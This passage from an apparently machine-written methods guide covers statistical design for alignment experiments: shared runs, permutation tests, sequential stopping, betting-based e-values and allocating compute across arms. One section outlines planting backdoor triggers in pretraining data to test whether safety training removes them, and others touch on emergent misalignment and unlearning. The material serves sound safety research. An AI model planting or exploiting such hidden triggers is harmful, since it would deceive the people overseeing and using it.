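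| Models can complete texts word for word without having seen them word for word | 74.4% of 1,000 deleted sequences |
| Models forget much of what they gain from a batch of data | The same pattern of gain and loss |

Bordt and Pawelczyk describe these as conceptual replications, meaning that the main finding held even if the numbers differed. Three of the other five experiments also produced results, and the remaining two only planted data for later use.

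The ten experiments barely changed the model overall. It scored 55.15% on benchmark questions kept out of the training data, against 55.51% for a baseline with the same starting weights and, apart from the experiments, the same data. Its loss was 2.6100, against 2.6088 for the baseline. That difference of 0.0012 is smaller than the seed SD of about 0.008 that Kim and colleagues found in the loss of smaller models.

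Some of the ten experiments are better supported than others because their units differ. For the experiment on secrets, the researchers randomly split conversations into 29 groups of 4,000 and a held-out set, so the run contained its own controls. The mathematics experiment replaced 0.09% of the data with synthetic word problems and compared the finished model with the baseline, so each arm had only one run. Accuracy on two-step problems rose from 16% to 79%, which a chance difference between runs could hardly explain. The researchers also report a small but significant gain on problems longer than any in the training data, such as 7.2% against 4.6% on 11-step problems. Their intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between runs, so another seed might not reproduce this gain.

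### Testing for interactions before the run

For experiments to share a run safely, each one's outcome should have the same distribution whether or not the other experiments are present. Checking this directly for ten experiments would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pretraining runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk approximate this check with short branches from an existing checkpoint. They train each branch for 100 steps, replacing about 1% of the data with material from one experiment, and then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. In the resulting table, the diagonal shows each experiment's effect on its own outcome, and the other cells show its effects on the other experiments' outcomes. One more branch includes all the experiments.

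To judge which effects exceed chance, they continued training for 2,000 steps without intervening, measured each outcome 20 times, and used the range of those scores to set the width of an interval.

They first tried the method on ten standard benchmarks, where they expected interactions. Training on the answers to one science test, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on its harder companion by 6.2 points, so the method can detect interactions. They found none among the experiments themselves, and none in models with 7 and 13 billion weights either. They could not use the method to check the experiment on deleted sequences, because training for 100 steps without a text does not undo the many earlier steps with it.

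This is good evidence against large, fast interactions, but weaker evidence against those that build up slowly over a whole pretraining run. Each cell of the table is also based on one short branch, judged against the noise within a single run. Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend the approach for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data, and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. An experiment with insecure code would be a bad choice for a shared run, since emergent misalignment could change the outcomes of the other experiments.

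### Null draws from symmetry

Sometimes a network's structure supplies the null draws without any planning before training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from independent random weights or one descends from the other. The method relies on hidden units, the internal elements of a network, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. Swapping two units along with all their weights changes their order in the file but not what the network computes.

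The usual ways of drawing starting weights treat all hidden units alike, and so do the usual training algorithms. A copy of model A with its units shuffled is therefore exactly as probable as model A itself. The test works as follows:

1. Measure how similar A's weights are to B's.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure again, 99 times.
3. Rank the original similarity among the 100 values.

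If A and B are independent, every rank is equally likely. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, their units match only in the original order, so that order ranks first and p = 0.01, the lowest value that 99 shuffles allow. A faster version of the test pairs each unit in A with its closest match in B and checks whether the pairs fall in the same order, which can give far smaller p-values.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. They also compared two 7-billion-weight models trained on the same data with different starting weights and data orders. The exact tests gave p-values from 0.06 to 0.93, as they should for independent models. These tests miss a relationship if somebody shuffles the units of a fine-tuned model before releasing it. Another test they developed is robust to shuffling but lacks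 the exact guarantee.

The order of the training data can play the same role. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the fact that models remember recently seen text better. If a developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model's familiarity with the texts should be unrelated to their order. Of over 40 fine-tuned models tested against the training order of their base models, all but six gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less.

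A researcher could use such tests to check that two public checkpoints come from separate runs before counting them as replicates. The tests cannot show whether an intervention changed a model's behaviour, because all the shuffled copies answer every prompt as the original does and so would get the same score for honesty, for instance.

### Which alignment questions are local

These designs suit a research question that divides into many items, where each item has its own outcome and treating one has little effect on the others. Honesty as a general disposition meets none of these conditions. Each training run gives only one outcome for it, no matter how many questions about honesty a researcher asks the model.

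The results of Tice and colleagues show how misleading a local design could be for such a question. Their documents about aligned AI lowered misalignment almost as much on the textbook questions, which the documents did not cover, as on the article questions. Comparing the two groups of questions within the one model, adjusted for their different baselines, would have given an effect of 2 points instead of 36. A within-run comparison subtracts the part of the effect that generalises, which is the part that matters most to alignment researchers.

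Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, are a better fit. A lab might want to know whether its safety training removes them. It could write 40 trigger strings, choose 20 at random to plant in pretraining documents along with the bad behaviour, complete the safety training, and test all 40. Suppose the model misbehaves on 15 of the planted triggers and one of the others. If planting had no effect, the probability of a split at least this lopsided would be about 0.000005, so the backdoors clearly survived in this model. The lab should also test a model without any planted triggers, because the poisoned one may have learned to misbehave at any odd string. That would make it more dangerous but shrink the gap, because it would misbehave more on the unplanted triggers too. Comparing two methods of safety training would again require several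 runs of each.

Unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge, can also be a local question. As Wei and colleagues suggest, the biographies they planted can stand in for private or dangerous information. A lab could take the biographies that appeared 64 times, choose half at random, and apply an unlearning method to those. The biographies with zero copies show how well the model predicts biographies it was never trained on. If it still predicts the unlearned biographies better than those, some of the knowledge remains. The lab can also check whether unlearning damaged nearby knowledge by comparing the model's predictions on the other half with those of a copy saved before unlearning.

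## Adding runs while results come in

Answering questions about a model's general behaviour takes several runs per arm, and a lab often can't tell beforehand how many. It can train a few runs, look at the result, and train more only if the answer is still unclear. This can save a lot of compute, but it raises the false positive rate unless the test accounts for the repeated looks.

### Why a lab can't just stop when p falls below 0.05

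Suppose a lab trains four runs per arm, gets p = 0.09, adds four more per arm and gets p = 0.04. It can't honestly report 0.04, because it would also have claimed an effect if the first p-value had been below 0.05, so an intervention with no effect had two chances to look significant. The textbook chapter *Error control* uses the term optional stopping for collecting more data after each non-significant result and stopping at the first significant one.

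Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how much the error grows for normally distributed outcomes with a known spread and equally spaced looks at the data. He also gave the stricter level that each look has to meet to keep the overall rate at 5%:

| Looks at the data | False positive rate, testing at 0.05 each time | Level needed at each look |
|---|---|---|
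| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.0221 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |

The false positive rate grows more slowly than the number of looks because each test reuses the earlier data. But it never levels off, so a lab with unlimited compute could eventually get a significant result for any intervention.

In Asjad's study of decompiled code, a researcher who stopped at the first significant result, with 12 functions, would have reported an effect that disappeared when the study reached 25 functions.

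Pocock's correction makes it harder to reach significance at the final analysis. In his example, a lymphoma trial analysed five times, tumours responded in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The final p-value of about 0.039 would have been significant in a trial with a single analysis, but the correction required 0.0158. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, which *Sequential methods and trial protocols* sets beside Pocock's, has much stricter thresholds for early analyses than for later ones. For five analyses they are 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0085, 0.0228 and 0.0417, so the same trial would have been significant at the end. The investigators would have had to choose that rule before seeing any results.

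With few runs, an exact test may be unable to reach the significance levels required at early looks. A two-sided permutation test needs at least five runs per arm to produce a p-value below 0.0158, and at least eleven per arm to produce one below 0.000005.

### Stopping at the first baseline that matches

A lab that compares one intervention run with a series of baseline runs can stop early without any correction, using a method that Besag and Clifford (1991) proposed for Monte Carlo tests. The lab chooses a maximum number of baseline runs, m, and a stopping count, h, in advance. It stops early if h baseline results are at least as extreme as the intervention result. If that happens after γ baseline runs, the p-value is h/γ. If the lab reaches m first, the p-value is the usual (b + 1)/(m + 1), where b is the number of baseline results at least as extreme as the intervention result.

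With h = 1 and at most 19 baselines, the lab trains baselines one at a time and stops at the first that matches or beats the intervention run. If that is the fifth baseline, p = 1/5. If none of the 19 does, p = 1/20. A useless intervention beats all 19 with probability 1/20, so the false positive rate is exactly 5%.

The expected number of baselines is easy to work out. The lab needs baseline k + 1 only if the intervention run has beaten the first k, which under the null hypothesis has probability 1/(k + 1). Adding these probabilities for k = 0 to 18 gives

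1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/19 ≈ 3.5

so a useless intervention costs about 3.5 baselines on average instead of 19, and half the time it costs only one. Training the baselines in parallel saves less. With five at a time (and four in the last batch), the average is about 6.5.

Stopping early loses no power at the 5% level, because once one baseline has matched the intervention run, a fixed test with 19 baselines could no longer be significant either. But Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values* that the method can stop early only when the evidence is weak. A positive result therefore still takes all 19 baselines. Stopping after one or two baselines also leaves the lab with almost no information about the seed SD, which it may want for its next study.

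The lab must also accept the result at its planned stopping point. Suppose it planned 19 baselines, one matched the intervention run, and it continued to 39 in the hope that no others would. If none did, the usual formula would give a p-value of 2/40 = 0.05. Allowing this second chance raises the false positive rate from 5% to 6.2%, and a third chance at 59 baselines raises it to 6.8%.

### Testing by betting

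Budgets and deadlines change, so a lab may want a test that remains valid whenever the lab stops adding runs. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, built one around a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each new baseline, on whether it will match the intervention run. The odds are fair if the null hypothesis is true, so a large gain is evidence against it.

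The fair odds come from ranks. Suppose that t − 1 baselines have finished and L of them matched or beat the intervention run. Under the null hypothesis, the next baseline does so with probability

(L + 1)/(t + 1)

The gambler divides their current wealth between the two outcomes. The stake on the outcome that occurs is divided by that outcome's probability under the null hypothesis and returned, and the other stake is lost. For example, a dollar staked on an outcome with probability 2/3 returns $1.50 if that outcome occurs. If the null hypothesis is true, the average wealth after the round equals the wealth before it, no matter how the gambler divides the money.

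The first version of the invented data-filter example has three baselines and one filtered model, which gives 12% misaligned answers. The table shows how two gamblers fare if three more baselines give 16%, 11% and 20%. The bold gambler bets everything on the filtered model staying ahead. The cautious one always bets 1/55 of their wealth on the next baseline matching it, the share Fischer and Ramdas recommend for a test at the 5% level.

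| Baseline | Misaligned answers | Chance under the null that the filtered model stays ahead | Bold wealth | Cautious wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1/2 | $2 | $1.96 |
| 2 | 21% | 2/3 | $3 | $2.89 |
| 3 | 24% | 3/4 | $4 | $3.79 |
| 4 | 16% | 4/5 | $5 | $4.65 |
| 5 | 11% | 5/6 | $0 | $0.51 |
| 6 | 20% | 5/7 | $0 | $0.70 |

The wealth at any stopping point is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair games, the chance of the wealth ever reaching $20 is at most 1/20 if the null hypothesis is true. A lab can therefore check the wealth after every run and claim significance at the 5% level as soon as it reaches $20. One divided by the highest wealth so far is a valid p-value at any time. If its cluster failed after the third baseline, the lab could report an e-value of 4 or a p-value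 of 0.25 and resume later without a penalty.

The bold strategy gives the same p-value as Besag and Clifford's test with h = 1, which is 1/5 here. The cautious strategy can recover from a loss but needs more baselines. With no losses, the bold strategy reaches $20 after 19 baselines and the cautious strategy after 44. With one early loss, the cautious strategy needs 53.

The cautious strategy is useful when each draw takes little compute. Fischer and Ramdas reanalysed a medical trial with 53 participants by shuffling the treatment labels on a computer. The cautious strategy rejected the null hypothesis after a median of 53 shuffles, compared with 200 for Besag and Clifford's method with h = 10. A lab that has to train a model for every draw rarely has enough compute for anything but the bold strategy.

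### Why no betting scheme beats the floor

Betting lets a lab stop at any time, but it can't get more evidence out of a given number of baselines than an exact test can. Suppose that m baselines have finished and the intervention run has beaten them all. Let w be the gambler's wealth in that case. Under the null hypothesis this case has probability 1/(m + 1), and wealth is never negative, so

1 ≥ average wealth ≥ w × 1/(m + 1)

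which means that w is at most m + 1. Three baselines can never turn $1 into more than $4, and reaching $20 takes at least 19. The bold strategy attains the maximum, so no cleverer way of betting on these comparisons could improve on it.

A lab can get past this limit by training more intervention runs. Suppose it trains a new pair in each round, one run from each arm, and the gambler bets everything on the intervention run doing better. Under the null hypothesis each bet has a one-in-two chance of winning, so each win doubles the gambler's wealth. Five wins in a row bring it to $32, using ten training runs instead of twenty.

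This design also has more power. For an effect of 2.8 seed SDs, five pairs have 89% power, compared with 80% for one intervention run against 19 baselines. The false positive rate is 1/32, or 3.1%. If the intervention does nothing, the lab loses a bet and stops after about four runs on average. These calculations are added here and assume normally distributed outcomes.

### A planned second look

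The bold gambler stops at the first loss, so it will often miss a moderate effect. A group-sequential design, common in clinical trials, analyses the data at a few planned points and divides the permitted 5% false-positive rate among them. With a permutation test, a lab can do this exactly by counting the ways to split the runs into two groups.

Suppose a lab can afford six runs per arm and would like to stop at four if the effect is obvious. It makes this one-sided plan before training:

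1. At four runs per arm, claim an effect only if the arms separate completely. This is one split out of 70, so it happens by chance 1.4% of the time.
2. Otherwise, train two more runs per arm, and claim an effect only if the observed split is among the 32 most extreme of the 924. This happens by chance 3.5% of the time.

The chance of a false positive at either look is at most the sum,

1/70 + 32/924 = 0.0489

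Allowing a 33rd split would bring the sum to exactly 0.05. A lab that tested only once, with six runs per arm, could use the 46 most extreme splits.

Suppose the first four filtered models give misaligned answers 12%, 14%, 15% and 19% of the time, and the first four baselines 18%, 20%, 21% and 24%. The arms overlap (19 is higher than 18), so the lab continues. The next two filtered models score 13% and 16%, and the next two baselines 17% and 22%. Only 4 of the 924 splits give a drop at least as large as the observed one, so the result is significant. The p-value to report is 1/70 + 4/924 = 0.019, not 0.004, because it has to include the chance of stopping at the first look.

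If the true effect is about 2.9 seed SDs, the first look would detect it 80% of the time, and the lab would train 8.8 runs on average instead of 12. With pretraining runs like those of Tice and colleagues, each early stop would save 80,000 H100-hours. The drawback is that the smallest effect the full design detects with 80% power rises from about 1.5 seed SDs to about 1.7.

The count of 924 assumes that all twelve runs are exchangeable, which may fail if the second batch ran months later on different software. The lab can then swap labels only within batches, which leaves 70 × 6 = 420 labellings. *Exact Permutational Tests for Group Sequential Clinical-Trials* (Mehta and colleagues, 1994) computes exact stopping boundaries for clinical trials with the same restriction. Complete separation at the first look accounts for 6 of the 420 labellings, and the lab can allow another 15 at the second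 look, for a total of 21/420, or exactly 0.05.

Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) built this kind of design into *AdaStop*, software for comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms. They tested it on existing scores for two algorithms that learn to control a simulated robot. With up to five looks and four new runs per arm each time, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used about 12 runs per arm on average. A single test needs 15 per arm for 80% power. With bad luck, though, a comparison would have used all 20 runs per arm, so a lab has to budget for that many.

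A test run too early can't detect an effect. When Mathieu and colleagues added one run per arm at a time and stopped at three, the power was zero, because a two-sided test on three runs per arm can't reach 0.05. Their guarantee also covers only the null hypothesis that the intervention changes nothing at all. In simulations with five looks and five runs per arm each time, two algorithms with equal averages looked different up to 9.5% of the time when one had a two-peaked outcome, and 20% of the time when one peak was rare. An alignment study where a few runs turn out badly could have the same problem.

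Runs don't always finish on schedule, so a lab may not know in advance when it will look at the results. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe a solution called alpha spending. Before the runs start, the lab chooses a curve that limits how much of the 5% it may have used by the time each share of the planned data is in. One such curve, modelled on the O'Brien–Fleming rule, allows about 1.6% by the time two-thirds of the runs have finished, close to the 1.4% in the plan above. The lab could cheat by looking more often when a result is nearly significant. DeMets and Lan report that this has very little effect on the false positive rate with the usual curves, though the most extreme abuse can double it.

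None of these designs corrects the size of the estimated effect. A lab stops early when the runs so far happen to show a large gap, so the gap at that point tends to be too large. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports a simulation with up to ten looks and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The average estimate was 0.53 among the trials that reached significance. A lab that needs a good estimate, for example to compare two safety methods, may do better to train all the runs it planned.

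### Re-estimating the number of runs

Sometimes a lab knows what size of effect matters but doesn't know the seed SD. It can train a first batch, estimate the SD, and then decide how many runs it needs. This is much safer than basing that decision on the p-value, because when outcomes are normally distributed, the spread within the arms is independent of the difference between their means.

Stein (1945) showed how to do this without raising the false positive rate. Adapted to two arms, the method takes n runs per arm, computes their pooled SD s, and sets the final number per arm at

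N = 2 × s² × (t₁ + t₂)² / δ²

rounded up, and never less than n. Here δ is the effect to detect, and t₁ and t₂ are the cut-offs of the t distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom for 5% significance and 80% power. At the end, the lab divides the difference between the averages of all the runs by s × √(2/N), still using s from the first batch.

With four runs per arm, t₁ is 2.45 and t₂ is 0.91. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points, the lab could stop at four runs per arm if s were 2 points, but would need 9 in total if s were 3 and 23 if s were 5. The power is at least 80% whatever the true seed SD, which no fixed number of runs can guarantee. The drawback is that the method ignores what the later runs reveal about the spread, because the test would no longer be exact if s were recomputed from all the runs.

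Stein's proof assumes normally distributed outcomes. When outcomes have two peaks, a bad run raises both the average and the spread, so a decision based on the spread is partly based on the average. The first batch may also contain no bad runs, which happens 17% of the time if the batch has eight runs and one run in five goes badly. The lab would then see a tiny s and conclude that it needs no more runs.

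A lab can avoid assuming normality by using a permutation test. A colleague hides the arm labels, and the lab uses the unlabelled scores to decide how many more runs to do. Swapping labels cannot change that decision, so the test remains exact if it swaps them only within batches.

### Stopping for futility

A lab can also stop adding runs because the result looks hopeless. This never raises the false positive rate, since it only removes chances to claim an effect. The lab can loosen its significance threshold in return only if it commits to obeying the futility rule.

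The usual guide to whether to continue is conditional power, the probability of reaching significance given the results so far and an assumed true effect. Suppose the gap in the two-look plan is only 0.2 seed SDs after four runs per arm. If the true effect were 1.5 seed SDs, the last four runs would produce a significant result about 11% of the time (treating the seed SD as known and approximating the permutation test by a normal one), so most labs would rather use those runs for something else.

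In the betting version, Fischer and Ramdas suggest stopping when the wealth falls below 5 cents. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of then reaching $20 is below 1 in 400. This rule suits tests with hundreds of draws. A lab using the cautious gambler's strategy would still have 51 cents after one early loss, so the rule would not yet apply. The lab would have to judge for itself whether it can afford the dozens more runs needed to recover.

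Mathieu and colleagues also tried stopping early when two algorithms seemed equivalent. In one simulated task, this settled every comparison after 10 of a possible 30 runs per algorithm, but they have not yet fully worked out the method's theoretical guarantees. Stopping for futility also weakens any claim of no effect, because with fewer runs the minimum detectable effect is larger than the lab planned for.

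### Choosing the next arm from the results

A lab might also use early results to decide which arm gets the next run. Trial designers and online advertisers do this with algorithms called bandits, which assign more patients or viewers to whichever option is ahead. With a handful of training runs, allocating runs this way distorts both the estimates and the test.

Suppose a recipe produces a good model half the time. If a lab trains a second model only when the first one is bad, the expected share of good models among its runs is 62.5%. If it trains a second model only when the first one is good, the expected share is 37.5%. Both results are biased, even though the lab counts every run, because the number of runs depends on how the earlier ones turned out.

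An ordinary permutation test also fails, because the rule makes some splits of the runs more likely than others even if the intervention does nothing. A lab that wrote its rule down exactly can fix the test by listing the scores in every possible order, applying the rule to each order as if the runs had arrived that way, and ranking the observed difference among the resulting differences. The lab can't do this if anyone assigned a run by intuition.

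Betting on pairs gives the lab more freedom. If each round has one run from each arm and a coin flip decides which of two training slots gets the intervention, each bet is fair regardless of earlier results. The lab can use those results to choose the size of the next bet, the next base model or when to stop, and the final wealth is still a valid e-value.

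## Dividing a fixed budget among arms and runs

Before the first run starts, most labs decide how many arms to have, how many runs each arm gets and how thoroughly to test each model. Formulas from medicine and economics give the allocation that makes the comparison most precise for a given compute budget. With fewer than about ten runs, though, these formulas can lead to a design that cannot produce a p-value of 0.05 or lower, so labs also have to check for that.

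### Test answers per run

Suppose a run costs C, scoring one answer costs c, and an arm has R runs with Q scored answers each. Let w be the variance of single scores around a model's own average. The arm's average then has variance (σ² + w/Q)/R, and the arm costs R(C + cQ). Doubling R halves the variance and doubles the cost, so the best Q is the one that minimises their product:

(σ² + w/Q)(C + cQ) = σ²C + wc + σ²cQ + wC/Q

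Only the last two terms depend on Q. One grows with Q and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

Q = √(C/c × w/σ²)

*So you want to run an experiment, now what?* (List, Sadoff and Wagner, 2010) gives the same rule for field experiments that treat whole villages, and *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives it for medical trials. The formula doesn't include the total budget, so a lab can calculate Q first and then train as many runs as it can afford.

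Suppose the seed SD is 3.44 points, as Chang and colleagues found for jailbreaks, single scores have an SD of 40 points, and each answer takes one GPU-second. For a LoRA fine-tune of one GPU-hour, the best number of questions per run, Q, is about 700. Using half or twice as many would raise the variance by only 7% for the same compute, so the exact number matters little. For a pretraining run of 20,000 GPU-hours, Q is about 99,000, which is more good questions than most alignment tests contain. But with 1,000 questions, the variance of a model's score is already within 14% of the limit set by the seed, and with 10,000 it is within 2%.

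The formula assumes each run gets its own questions. If all runs use the same questions, you can't learn from extra runs whether the effect would hold on other questions, so it is better to treat Q as a minimum.

The same rule gives the number of post-training seeds per pretraining run when the intervention is in pretraining. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, each pretraining rerun took about 745 GPU-hours and each post-training run about 30. Pretraining accounted for 32% of the variance and post-training for 19%. The best number is therefore √(745/30 × 19/32), or about four. For the same compute, four seeds per pretraining run would give about a fifth less variance than one.

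### One baseline for several interventions

A lab that tests K interventions can compare them all with one baseline arm. If each intervention has n runs and the baseline has m, every comparison has variance σ²(1/n + 1/m). Adding one run to every intervention arm costs K runs and lowers this variance by about σ²/n². Spending the same K runs on the baseline lowers it by about Kσ²/m². At the best split the two gains are equal, so

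m = √K × n

*Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* credits this rule to Dunnett. With four interventions, the baseline should have twice as many runs as each intervention arm.

Most of the reduction in variance comes from sharing one baseline among the interventions. For four interventions and N runs in total, each comparison has variance 16σ²/N if every intervention has its own baseline arm, 10σ²/N if they share one baseline and all five arms are the same size, and 9σ²/N if the shared baseline is sized by the square-root rule.

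When there are few runs, the smallest attainable p-value can affect how best to divide them. Twelve runs allow four baselines and two runs for each of four interventions, but a permutation test comparing two runs with four cannot give a one-sided p-value below 1/15. Adding a fifth baseline lowers the minimum to 1/21, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

When interventions share a baseline, chance variation in the baseline runs also shifts every comparison in the same direction. If each arm has the same number of runs, the errors of any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. The square-root rule lowers it to 1/(1 + √K), or 0.33 for four interventions. *Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder* notes that other rules may work better when arms join or leave during a trial. A lab that adds an intervention months later would probably need new baselines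 anyway.

### Arms that differ in cost or spread

Suppose the two arms have seed SDs σ₁ and σ₀ and cost c₁ and c₀ per run. One more GPU-hour buys 1/c₁ of a run in the intervention arm, which lowers the variance by σ₁²/(c₁n₁²). Setting this equal to the gain from a GPU-hour in the baseline arm gives

n₁/n₀ = (σ₁/σ₀) × √(c₀/c₁)

List and colleagues also give this rule. If the intervention doubles the cost of a run, the baseline should have about 1.4 times as many runs as the intervention. *Optimal allocation of sample size for randomization-based inference from 2^K factorial designs* (2023) extends the rule to experiments that combine several treatments.

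The number of runs in each arm should depend on the spread between runs. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, show that the number of clusters in an arm should increase with the SD between clusters, and the number of measurements with the SD within them. In one of their examples, a school exercise programme makes schools much more alike, so the best design assigns only 24% of schools to the programme. They also consider a minimum of ten schools per arm, because small arms are more likely to be unbalanced and rule out some common analyses. Similarly, a lab should keep at least two runs in each arm.

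Labs rarely know the two SDs well enough to use the rule. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, shows that even a perfect choice can at most halve the variance compared with equal arms. The excess variance of equal arms is

(σ₁ − σ₀)²/(σ₁ + σ₀)²

which is 11% when one SD is twice the other and 25% when it is three times as large.

A lab that estimates the SDs from a small pilot can lose more than that. Suppose both arms have the same SD and the lab trains two pilot runs in each. One estimate will be more than three times the other 41% of the time. If the lab followed those estimates, it would put over three-quarters of the remaining runs in one arm and raise the variance by at least a third. In Yamin's simulations of field experiments, this approach with a pilot of 30 people had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings, because some pilots led it to assign nobody to one arm. Equal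 assignment never lost more than 0.84% in the two-arm settings. Yamin proposes a rule that departs from equal assignment only as far as confidence intervals for the SDs justify. With a handful of runs, those intervals are so wide that the rule would recommend equal or nearly equal arms.

### Eight pretraining runs, four ways

A lab with 160,000 H100-hours can do eight pretraining runs like those of Tice and colleagues. It could divide them in any of these ways:

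| Design | Smallest one-sided p-value | Standard error of each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One intervention run, seven baselines | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1.07σ |
| Four runs in each of two arms | 1/70 = 0.014 | 0.71σ |
| Four arms with two runs each | 1/6 = 0.167 per pair of arms | 1.00σ |
| Two interventions combined, two runs per combination | 1/36 = 0.028 for each intervention | 0.71σ |

One run against seven is the least precise design and can't reach significance at 0.05. Four arms of two runs can't either if the lab compares the arms in pairs. The lab could test whether any of the four arms differ, and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/105, but a significant result wouldn't show which arms differed. Repeating each of Tice and colleagues' four models once would produce this four-arm design. It would give a first estimate of the seed SD, but no exact test of a single intervention could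 reach 0.05.

The last row is a two-by-two factorial design, which tests two interventions at once by training models with neither, either or both. In this invented example, the lab filters out AI discussion in half the runs and adds documents about aligned AI in half. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers:

| | No added documents | Aligned documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 24, 20 | 12, 10 |
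| Filtered | 17, 15 | 7, 5 |

Every run helps test both interventions. To test the filter, the lab compares the top row with the bottom row, using a permutation test that swaps "filtered" labels only between runs in the same column. Each column has six possible labellings, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 in total. In each column, every filtered run scores lower than every unfiltered run, so no other labelling gives as large a drop, and p = 1/36. The test for the documents swaps labels within each row instead, and also gives p = 1/36.

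Swapping labels across the whole table would be a mistake, because the documents make the columns differ even if the filter does nothing. It would also hide the effect here, since 11 of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs give a drop at least as large, making p 0.16. *Breakdown of local information processing may underlie isoflurane anesthesia effects* (2016) gives the same reason for shuffling one factor only within levels of the other in its own test.

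A third intervention would need eight combinations with one run each. *Functional Response Designs via the Analytic Permutation Test* (2020) explains that a test of one intervention has to hold all the others fixed. That leaves four pairs of runs, which can be labelled in 2⁴ = 16 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16 = 0.0625.

### When interventions interact

A factorial design estimates the average effect of the filter over models with and without the added documents. That average can mislead if the effect of one intervention depends on the other. Tice and colleagues trained one model for each combination of the two. The filter lowered misalignment by 14 points when there were no added documents, but the model with both interventions did about as well as the one with documents alone. A factorial analysis would give an average drop of roughly 7 points, which describes neither case.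 Safety interventions may often interact this way, because once one has removed most of the bad behaviour, little remains for another to remove.

Interactions are hard to detect because the estimate subtracts one difference from another, which makes its standard error twice that of an average effect. With eight runs, an interaction has to exceed about five times the standard deviation across seeds to be detected with 80% power. Ordinary shuffling can't test for an interaction, because any shuffle that removes it also removes the separate effects. *A comparison of efficient permutation tests for unbalanced ANOVA* (2013) describes a scheme that makes matching swaps in both columns, but with two runs per combination it leaves too few relabellings for the p-value to reach 0.05.

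List and colleagues point out that if interventions don't interact, testing n of them requires only n + 1 combinations instead of 2ⁿ. This smaller design can't be used to check whether they interact. For alignment work, a factorial design is most useful when a lab would be willing to deploy both interventions together and has reason to think they work through different mechanisms.

### Dose series

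Many interventions come in amounts, such as the share of pretraining text that describes aligned AI. A lab can train one model at each of k doses and test whether the outcomes fall in the predicted order. If the dose has no effect and the runs are exchangeable, all k! orders are equally likely, so the smallest one-sided p-value is

1/k! = 1/(k × (k − 1) × … × 1)

If k runs each get a different dose, and the test is whether their results fall in the predicted order, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/k!. This is 1/6 for three runs, 1/24 for four and 1/120, or about 0.008, for five. If five runs are instead split between two arms, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10. OpenAI's comparison of three midtrained models amounted to a dose test with k = 3, so its p-value could not be lower than 1/6.

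Suppose the lab adds documents at five rising doses and the models give 24%, 21%, 22%, 15% and 9% misaligned answers. One pair, 21% and 22%, is in the wrong order. Five of the 120 possible orders have at most one pair reversed (the perfect order and four with a single swap of neighbours), so p = 5/120 = 0.042. With two pairs reversed, p would be 14/120, or 0.12.

The test can have low power despite the low minimum. If a total effect of four seed SDs is spread evenly over the five doses, neighbouring doses differ by only one SD, and chance reverses any given pair of neighbours 24% of the time. Power is even lower if the effect appears only above some threshold. If only the highest dose works, the other four models fall in random order, and the result is significant at most one time in six, however strong the effect.

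The test also assumes that the lab predicted the direction and that nothing else changes with the dose. If higher doses also mean more total training, for example, the extra training could produce the order. Even a perfect order doesn't establish which doses differ from zero or the shape of the curve. With one run per dose, a dip in the middle could be a real effect or a lucky seed. A reversal is plausible in alignment work, since Tice and colleagues' model with added documents about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the baseline after post-training.

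Spreading runs over many doses also measures a straight-line effect inefficiently. List and colleagues show that the best design puts half the runs at each end of the range. With five runs, spacing the doses evenly gives the estimated slope about twice the variance it would have with two runs at one end and three at the other. If the curve may bend once, they recommend putting half the runs in the middle and a quarter at each end.

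Repeating each dose is a good compromise. Eight runs, two at each of four doses, can be arranged in 8!/(2!)⁴ = 2,520 ways, so a test that uses the expected order of the doses can reach a p-value as small as 0.0004. Comparing the same arms in pairs can't give a p-value below 1/6. The repeated doses also give an estimate of the seed SD.

### Many small runs or a few large ones

One pretraining run like those of Tice and colleagues uses about as much compute as 25 runs of the 1-billion-parameter models that Chang and colleagues retrained. A lab with a fixed budget can therefore get a precise answer about small models or a rough answer about larger ones.

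In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) chose many small runs, training tiny two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples given. One arm began with mostly one task and moved gradually to an even mix, while the other used an even mix throughout. With 100 seeds per arm, every network in the first arm learned to do both tasks on new strings, but only 22 in the second did. With three seeds per arm, there would have been a 47% chance that no network in the second arm succeeded.

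The successful networks were then taught to refuse one of the two tasks. Networks from the uneven curriculum were better at refusing that task without also refusing the other. The evidence is strong within the experiment, but the "harmful" behaviour was copying a symbol. It is still unknown whether the order of pretraining data would make safety training more precise in a language model.

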